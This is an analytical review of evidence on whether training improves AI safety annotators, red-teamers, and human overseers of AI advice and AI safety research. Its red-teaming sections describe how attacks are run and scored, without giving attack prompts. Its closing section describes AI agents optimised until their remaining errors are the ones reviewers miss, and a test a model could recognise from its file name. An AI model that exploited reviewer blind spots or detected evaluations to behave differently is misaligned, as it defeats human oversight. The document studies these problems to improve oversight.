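Calibration meetings and frame-of-reference training are meant to make annotators agree. Many quality-control methods also treat disagreement as error. According to *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, these methods assume that most workers are reliable and that a worker who usually agrees with the majority is more likely to be reliable. This makes sense if the question has one right answer and workers make independent mistakes.

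Others argue that disagreement between annotators can be informative. Gautam and Srinath note that careful, well-informed annotators may disagree consistently because an item has more than one correct label. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends taking into account annotators' beliefs about racism, free speech and the harm of hate speech. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that future studies of subjective tasks keep several perspectives instead of requiring one correct label.

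In 2025 researchers at three universities analysed 36,400 safety judgements that 104 raters had made about 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies from LaMDA, a Google language model. Asian raters called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and raters from other groups 33.9%. The difference between Asian and white raters was statistically significant, but the study included only 21 Asian and 25 white raters. Differences by age and gender were small and not significant.

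The researchers describe the racial differences as bias, but they did not compare each group's accuracy, so their analysis can't establish that one group was wrong. Some raters may have recognised harms that others missed, and some may have had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. Experts had classified a fifth of the conversations as "debatable", so they did not expect every case to have a clear answer.

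Majority voting can enlarge such differences. Suppose each rater in one group has a 39% chance of flagging a conversation and each rater in another has a 29% chance. If raters judge independently, a majority vote of three will flag the conversation 34% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, which widens the gap from 10 points to 14. If a developer then trains everyone to match the second group, agreement will rise, but the data will no longer show that the first group saw more danger.

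Larger simulated teams drawn from these raters agreed more, with average reliability rising from 62% for teams of three to 70% for teams of ten. More diverse teams were also more reliable, which suggests that diversity doesn't have to prevent agreement. But the more diverse teams also tended to be larger, so size may explain some or all of the difference.

Whether disagreement is a mistake depends largely on the question annotators answer. "Does this reply break our rule against giving drug doses?" has a right answer if the rule is clear, so it is reasonable to train people to agree on it. People may honestly give different answers to "Would this reply hurt someone like you?" Sap and colleagues separated the two kinds of question to some extent by asking whether a tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended the worker. If a developer asks only "Is this harmful?", annotators must guess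 which kind of question the developer means.

Some disagreement also reflects prejudice. An annotator with racist beliefs may honestly see nothing wrong with an anti-Black post, but a developer with a rule against racist abuse has no reason to use that opinion to decide whether the post breaks it.

### Has a course taught a standard or silenced disagreement?

Researchers could tell these effects apart by randomly assigning people within each demographic group to one of three conditions. People in the first would learn the developer's rule and the reasons for it, and practice applying it. Those in the second would do the same practice but learn only how most other raters had answered. Those in the third would only read the basic instructions. Everyone would then judge new conversations, some that the rule covers and some that it leaves open, and answer two questions about each.

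| Question | If people learned a standard | If they suppressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does this break the rule? | Accuracy rises in every group | Agreement rises more than accuracy |
| Would this harm someone like you? | Differences between groups remain | Differences between groups shrink |
| The same personal question, asked anonymously with no reward for agreement | Answers stay the same | The earlier differences return |

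The labels for the first question should come from the people whose policy the rule expresses. The second question has no reference label, so researchers should keep every answer rather than take a majority vote. If the people who learned the rule answer much like those who saw only the majority's verdicts, the course has probably taught them to conform.

Someone who learns how African American English works may sincerely stop finding a phrase offensive, so smaller differences on the personal question don't always mean that people are hiding their views. If their view has really changed, the change should remain when they answer anonymously.

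Such a test would need many more people than the LaMDA analysis had. To detect a course that halved the gap between two groups, researchers would have to compare the gap among trained raters with the gap among untrained ones. The difference between those gaps has twice the variance of a single gap and is half the size of the untrained gap, so each group would need about eight times as many raters in each condition for the same statistical certainty. Going by the Asian and white raters in that analysis, that is roughly 180 people from each group in each condition.

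## Does training make better red-teamers?

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether training makes better red-teamers, though researchers have studied how instructions affect red-teaming and how much red-teamers differ from one another. Annotators judge the items a developer sends them, but red-teamers also have to find failures, and a course might improve one skill without the other.

### What should a red-teaming course improve?

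Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that made the system produce something harmful. If red-teamers score their own attempts, this figure depends on how they judge replies as well as on how often they succeed. Suppose a trained and an untrained group each make 100 attempts, and 20 attempts in each group really succeed. The untrained red-teamers count 18 of those 20 as successes, along with six harmless replies, and report a success rate of 24%. The trained ones, who were warned about subtle harms in their course, count 19 of the 20 along with 16 harmless replies, and report 35%. The course has made them more willing to call a reply harmful but no better at finding failures.

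To measure finding by itself, someone who doesn't know which red-teamers took the course should confirm each failure. Researchers can then compare the groups on four outcomes:

- **Distinct confirmed failures per hour.** Ten attempts that expose the same fault count once.
- **Severity.** A reply that could help someone injure people matters more than a rude one.
- **Coverage.** This is the number of risk areas, such as privacy or medical advice, in which the group found at least one failure.
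- **Reproducibility.** A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so researchers should repeat each successful attempt and count how often the failure recurs.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), practitioners said they care about coverage, diversity and efficiency. However, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate but only 11 measured how diverse the attacks were.

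A high success rate can hide poor coverage, as in this invented comparison:

| | Naive team | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 20 hours of work | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmed successes | 30 | 60 |
| Success rate | 30% | 60% |
| Distinct failures | 20 | 12 |
| Distinct failures per hour | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Severe failures among them | 2 | 5 |
| Risk areas with a failure, out of ten | 8 | 3 |

The trained team's course took its examples from three risk areas, and the team kept returning to what had worked, so most of its 60 successes repeat the same 12 failures. A developer who hired only this team would miss failures in at least five risk areas. But the trained team found more of the severe failures, so a developer worried about one particular danger might prefer it. If four failures appear on both teams' lists, the teams together found 28 different failures, and hiring only one team would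 miss at least eight of them.

The count of distinct failures depends on how researchers define "distinct". Two replies that give the same dangerous information in different words could count as one failure or two. Researchers should choose the definition before the test.

### Some crowdworkers are much more effective than others

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's language models. The workers read short instructions with a list of possible topics, and were otherwise free to be creative. About 50 workers made around 80% of the 38,961 attempts.

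The researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness from the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by another model. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Training might help the weaker workers, but these differences don't show that it would. The best workers may have had more talent, chosen easier topics or improved with practice. A researcher could check for improvement by comparing each worker's early and late attempts on the same model. Comparing busy workers with occasional ones would be misleading, because people who do well may be more likely to continue.

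Some weak results had more to do with how workers were paid than with their skill. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some submitted many near-copies of the same attempt. Paying for distinct failures might improve the results more cheaply than a training course.

The workers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models' training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have suggested this in the instructions, which they had kept loose to encourage creativity. In informal tests, the research team found successful kinds of attack that the workers hadn't tried. But the team knew the models far better than the workers did, so this comparison, like the one between physicians and crowdworkers, doesn't show what a training course would add.

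### When does an attempt count as a success?

Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge each of 1,000 attempts on the five-point scale that the red-teamers had used for their own work. Agreement among the reviewers and the red-teamer was low, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer. If 0.49 is roughly the average over all pairs of raters, the kappa between red-teamers and reviewers was only about 0.43. The red-teamers may have overrated their own work or better understood what they were trying to make the model do.

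Automated evaluators disagree too. Wan and colleagues had eight of them judge the same 1,040 replies from two models. Depending on the evaluator, a model's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as successful attacks. The evaluators relied on models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

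Part of the problem is that "success" has more than one meaning. In an example from the same paper, a model told to write fake news produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The headline is unlikely to fool anyone. Some evaluators would still call this a success because the model didn't refuse, while others would look for a plausible harm.

Frame-of-reference training could teach red-teamers which meaning of harm to use, if the developer has chosen one. Of the 76 papers, 23 did not define harm, so a trainer would have had no standard to teach. Some verdicts also need subject knowledge, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers understood enough chemistry to tell if a reply about making drugs was dangerous.

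### Structured instructions and matched red-teamers

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether more detailed instructions give developers better control over what red-teamers examine. For each conversation, software gave the red-teamer a rule for the chatbot to break, a kind of user to imitate and a level of aggressiveness. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. The red-teamer then chose a topic.

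Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with those from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from a 2023 public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 themes. The percentages and the last row below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest theme | Help with malicious acts | Refusals and AI training | Gender and race bias |
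| Conversations in the three largest themes | 52% | 43% | 56% |
| Themes with at least 1% of conversations | 14 | 16 | 13 |

STAR's red-teamers mostly kept to the topics they were assigned, bias and medical questions. Weidinger and colleagues judged from a map of the conversations that STAR's coverage was about as broad as that of the other two exercises. By these counts it was slightly narrower, which seems a small drawback given the extra control. But the exercises used different people and models, and the themes describe what people talked about, not which failures they found.

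All three exercises largely missed requests for advice and recommendations, which made up 30% of a set of conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad, but only about 1% or less of each red-teaming set. A developer could correct this by adding such requests to the instructions, without training anyone.

STAR also tested whether people are better at getting a chatbot to break a rule when the attack targets their own demographic group. Members of the targeted group succeeded in 26% of conversations and other red-teamers in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Group membership did affect how annotators judged the conversations. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with about 39% for other annotators. The difference was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

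Without reference labels, the higher figure doesn't prove that members of the group judged more accurately, though they more often noticed indirect references to the group. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members' experience gives their verdicts more authority. STAR tested instructions and selection, but it did not compare people who had taken a training course with people who had not.

Instructions can also change the success rate, at least for machines. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model 45 versions of instructions that people had written for human red-teamers, and had it attack five models. It succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Its success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. The versions with examples differed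 in other ways too, so the examples may not have caused the whole gain. The study didn't measure the variety of attacks, and examples can narrow what people produce. A course built around examples could create a team like the trained one in the invented comparison. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace studies of people.

### What do developers disclose about their red-teamers?

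An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. It found no standard for reporting who took part or what they did. Crowdworkers and contest participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. The reports usually gave the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. None of the six exercises gave a crowd the same time and resources as experts, so they don't show how much of the experts' success came from skill.

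Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about each red-teaming exercise. The questions cover the red-teamers' expertise, diversity, incentives and instructions, but not whether they had any training. The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues covers 228 exercises and automated methods and identifies 13 ways in which their instructions and set-ups vary, but training isn't one of them. Some reports did not describe the instructions at all.

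A developer could disclose much more without helping an attacker, including how long the red-teamers trained, whether they practised with feedback, how they scored on a test afterwards and how many failed it. Readers could then at least see whether two exercises used red-teamers with similar preparation.

### The missing trial

A limited search of research preprints found no trial that randomly assigned novices to red-team training or to no training. The search did not cover public red-teaming events or security education, so such a trial may exist.

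A useful trial would test a course in finding failures separately from a course in judging them. After a short baseline session, researchers would randomly assign novices to one course, the other, both or neither. Anyone who didn't take a course would spend the same time practising without guidance, and a fifth group would read only the basic instructions.

Everyone would then spend four hours attacking a model that did not appear in the courses, and researchers would score the results on the four outcomes for finding. To test judging, researchers would have everyone judge the same old conversations, then compare their answers with reference labels from a written policy to calculate discrimination and response bias. A few weeks later, they would repeat both tests with a newer model. Developers fix the faults red-teamers report, so a course that teaches only last year's faults will soon be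 out of date.

If a course sends everyone to the same risk areas, each person may find more failures while the team as a whole finds fewer distinct ones. Researchers could measure a team's coverage by repeatedly drawing ten people at random from the trained group and ten from the untrained group, then counting the distinct failures each ten found.

The trial would need many people, because red-teamers differ so much. For an average count, the number of people on each side of a comparison is:

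n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

Suppose novices find an average of five distinct failures each, with a standard deviation of five. To detect a gain of one failure per person, a trial would need about 392 people who take the course and 392 who don't. If baseline results correlate at 0.6 with later results, adjusting for the baseline reduces this to about 251 per group. With the same adjustment, detecting a gain of 2.5 failures would take about 40 per group. A trial with as many people as Ganguli and colleagues recruited could therefore detect the larger gain but would probably miss the smaller one.

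In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automated red-teaming model outperformed human red-teamers on one dataset, but they caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that the model missed. Researchers testing a training course could therefore run an automated red-teamer on the same system first, then separately count the failures that only people found. If the course raised the total number of failures people found but not the number that only people found, it would be teaching them work that software could do.

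## Can training help people who check AI advice or audit AI systems?

In some experiments, training has made people better at checking automated advice, but mainly for the kinds of failure they had practised on. The people who do this checking include doctors who ask a chatbot about a diagnosis, operators who supervise a machine, and auditors who review evidence that an AI system is safe. They often work with systems that are usually right, which makes the occasional mistake easy to miss.

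### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. A course that reduces one can increase the other. As in the earlier example of a course on confirmation bias, people may catch more wrong answers but get fewer answers right overall, because they also reject good advice from a system that is usually right. Testing such a course only with wrong advice would make it look successful.

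Zhang et al. measure overreliance as the share of tasks in which a person agrees with a wrong AI prediction. This is easy to count, but it includes tasks where the person would have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers can compare each person's answers with and without the advice to find out whether it changed their mind.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) made that comparison for 46 physicians and 736 answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians who had been right resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. They were therefore about as likely to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. But helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, presumably because the model gave far more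 right advice than wrong. Making these physicians more suspicious of all the model's advice could easily have prevented more helpful changes than harmful ones.

The physicians' behaviour also depended on whether the advice came with a supporting citation:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after being right | 92% | 35% |

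Doctors were much more likely to follow advice with a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cited advice may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. A course that taught doctors to ignore citations would probably reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. To improve their judgement, it would have to teach them which citations deserve trust.

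### Practising with automation that fails

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it enough. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its conclusions by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

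All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two faults in one half of the group, but worked perfectly for the other half. This second half was a demanding control group because it had the same warning and practice, and lacked only the experience of failure.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had evidently learned from its own mistake, while the other group had learned the same lesson in training. Learning it in advance matters much more if the first missed alarm could kill someone than if the operator can correct the mistake.

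The training also helped only with the kind of error it had covered. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the training included false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. By analogy, someone who has practised spotting a chatbot's invented citations may still trust its arithmetic.

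More checking doesn't always expose the error either. A fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to disprove it. Similarly, some of the freelancers who researched a chatbot's wrong answers became more confident in those answers.

These results come from 23 students, after one exclusion, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment doesn't contradict that, since training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The review also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The students had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol on the screen while they supervised the system,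 and a course cannot increase the amount of attention a person has.

Professional experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system seem credible, which is the opposite of the training that helped the engineering students. None of the radiologists took a course, and the comparison by experience has the same weakness as any comparison between experts and novices.

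### Teaching people when a model is wrong

If a system's failures are predictable, trainers can try to teach people where to expect them. Several experiments have tested tutorials that do this, mostly with models that are now old.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model could do this with 86% accuracy, partly because fake reviews often name the city, whereas real guests mention particular places. The researchers randomly assigned 480 crowdworkers to one of five tutorials or to no training. Some tutorials listed guidelines, some gave ten practice reviews with the telling words highlighted, and one did both.

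After the tutorials, people working without the model were about 60% accurate. Every trained group scored higher than the untrained one, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials. The most popular tutorial combined guidelines with examples. 90% of the people who took it called it useful, although its benefit was not clearly distinguishable from chance. In a pilot study, some students simply memorised words, including one who recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

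This tutorial taught people to imitate the model rather than check it. The model had classified all the practice reviews correctly, so nobody saw it make a mistake during practice. In a second experiment, people who could see the highlighted words during the test scored above 70%. But everyone had taken the tutorial, and Lai and colleagues note that people in earlier research had done about as well with highlights and hardly any training.

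Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught people where an AI went wrong. Crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could either write their own answer or let the AI answer. Before the test, one group worked through nine examples. For each, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and some similar questions, then wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. The control group had no lessons but, unlike the trained group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

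| Average score | Nine lessons | No lessons, but AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Trained people did better on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they handed to the AI, so the training made no overall difference. The control group's extra information may have hidden a benefit. Half of the 50 trainees wrote accurate rules about the AI, such as which topics it was bad at, and they averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the training works when people draw the right lesson, but careful readers would probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly.

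The AI in this experiment was set up to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers had first examined a leading real model and found only a few small areas where it made systematic errors. As models improve, trainers may have fewer simple rules to teach, because the remaining errors will be rarer and more scattered.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) built on this work. Software looked for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". In each lesson, people tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and a recommendation. They repeated the lessons they got wrong. Everyone, including people who had no lessons, first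 saw a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on particular types of cases.

| Accuracy | Finding traffic lights in blurred photos | Multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons, but recommendations on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

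With the photos, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, and the trained group did better than either people or the AI alone. Another group received simpler lessons, with feedback but without such descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Because that group's gain was not significant, the researchers argue that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the benefit of the full lessons. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.9, so practice and feedback may well explain most of the improvement.

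The lessons did not help with GPT-3.5's answers. The researchers suggest that people could already tell when to be careful, because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty. People also had much less relevant knowledge than the model. If they distrusted the AI on a photo, they could look again and had a good chance of being right, but if they distrusted GPT-3.5 on a question they couldn't answer, they had no better answer to use instead.

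### Courses on language models, and the doctors who took one

Schools have begun to test lessons on using chatbots, with mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly assigned final-year high school students either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce that share. This fits the spacecraft experiment, in which a warning had much less effect than experiencing a failure.

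*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lesson improved how middle-school pupils regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two results may be compatible, since pupils can learn to question a chatbot more without getting better at recognising its wrong answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a much longer course. Their 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unchanged recommendations and half to receive recommendations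 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases.

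Physicians in the trial did badly when the AI was wrong, even after a fairly long course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust. Even a physician who recognised and ignored every error would have had useful help on only three cases instead of six.

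To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians and give flawed advice to half of each group. If flawed advice lowered scores by 20 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have reduced the loss by six points. They would also have to check that trained physicians still benefited from correct advice, since physicians could also avoid being misled by not consulting ChatGPT at all.

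Two related trials also don't show whether training helps, because all the physicians in them had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

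A change to the screen can therefore help people who have already been trained. But the traffic light's ratings came from three other language models, so besides reminding physicians to be careful, it gave them a second opinion on the case in front of them, which no course could do. The method will probably fail when all the models make the same mistake.

### What does the EU's AI Act ask of human overseers?

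The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, Article 14 requires developers to make it possible for the people who oversee a system to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

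Neither article requires overseers to pass a test or requires evidence that their training works. An employer could offer a course as long as the one the Pakistani physicians took and still not know whether it had made anyone better at catching errors.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Auditors of advanced AI systems may face a harder problem than doctors do. Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and people review that research. They argue that this process could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

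Their main reason is optimisation. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. In a simplified example, an agent's work contains 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. The developer then trains the agent until it no longer makes the errors they caught, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. With the same skill, the reviewers will now catch only about 18% of the remaining errors.

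A course that taught reviewers to catch 30% of subtle errors would raise that figure to 36%. But if the developer then trained the agent on these reviewers' verdicts, most of the remaining errors would again be ones they missed.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can recognize the test from the file name. A reviewer who has spent years checking human research might not think to look there. A trainer can easily add this example to a course, but only after someone has noticed it.

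Auditors must also combine many pieces of evidence, which may share a flaw. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, then reads ten studies, each with a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is safe rises to 99.9%. If all ten repeat the evidence of one study because they depend on the same assumption, it rises only to 67%. Trainers could teach auditors to look for assumptions that studies share. That should help with stated assumptions, but less with those that nobody has recognised.

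### Can auditors learn without finding out whether they were right?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had often disagreed about how far to trust experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The field must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of their judgement when neither condition holds.

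Safety auditors often lack feedback on their judgements. A developer cannot release a possibly dangerous system just to find out whether it does harm, so auditors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its behaviour in tests. Other sciences have recovered from long-held mistakes because experiments eventually exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the invisible "aether" that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

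Bowkis and colleagues accept that selecting and training judges could improve human judgement, but they expect such measures to be insufficient. Training could still be worthwhile, provided nobody treats completing a course as proof that auditors will catch the important problems.

The best reply to their argument is that trainers can give feedback by using problems whose answers they know. For testing oversight methods, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can check but a non-specialist finds hard, and completed research whose results the AI agents have not seen. They also propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team looks for them. Trainers could use the same material to teach auditors, who would give a verdict, learn the answer and see what they had missed.

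In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge arguments about a text they had not read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two opposing advocates, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer in half the cases. The study compared argument formats, so it doesn't show whether judges improve with practice. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning judges to learn the right answer either after every debate or only at the end, then having both groups judge new debaters on new texts.

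Practice on known problems will help auditors only if the errors resemble the ones they will meet at work. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training AI agents on easier tasks. If nobody can score the real task, nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over. Researchers can still make the practice more realistic. After a course, they could use problems with known answers to train an agent to produce work that the trained auditors approve of, then give that work to trained and untrained auditors. If the trained auditors still caught more errors, developers would have some reason to expect the course to help even when an agent has been optimised to win auditors' approval. If their advantage disappeared, the course would have taught them to catch only the errors that the agent could learn to avoid.
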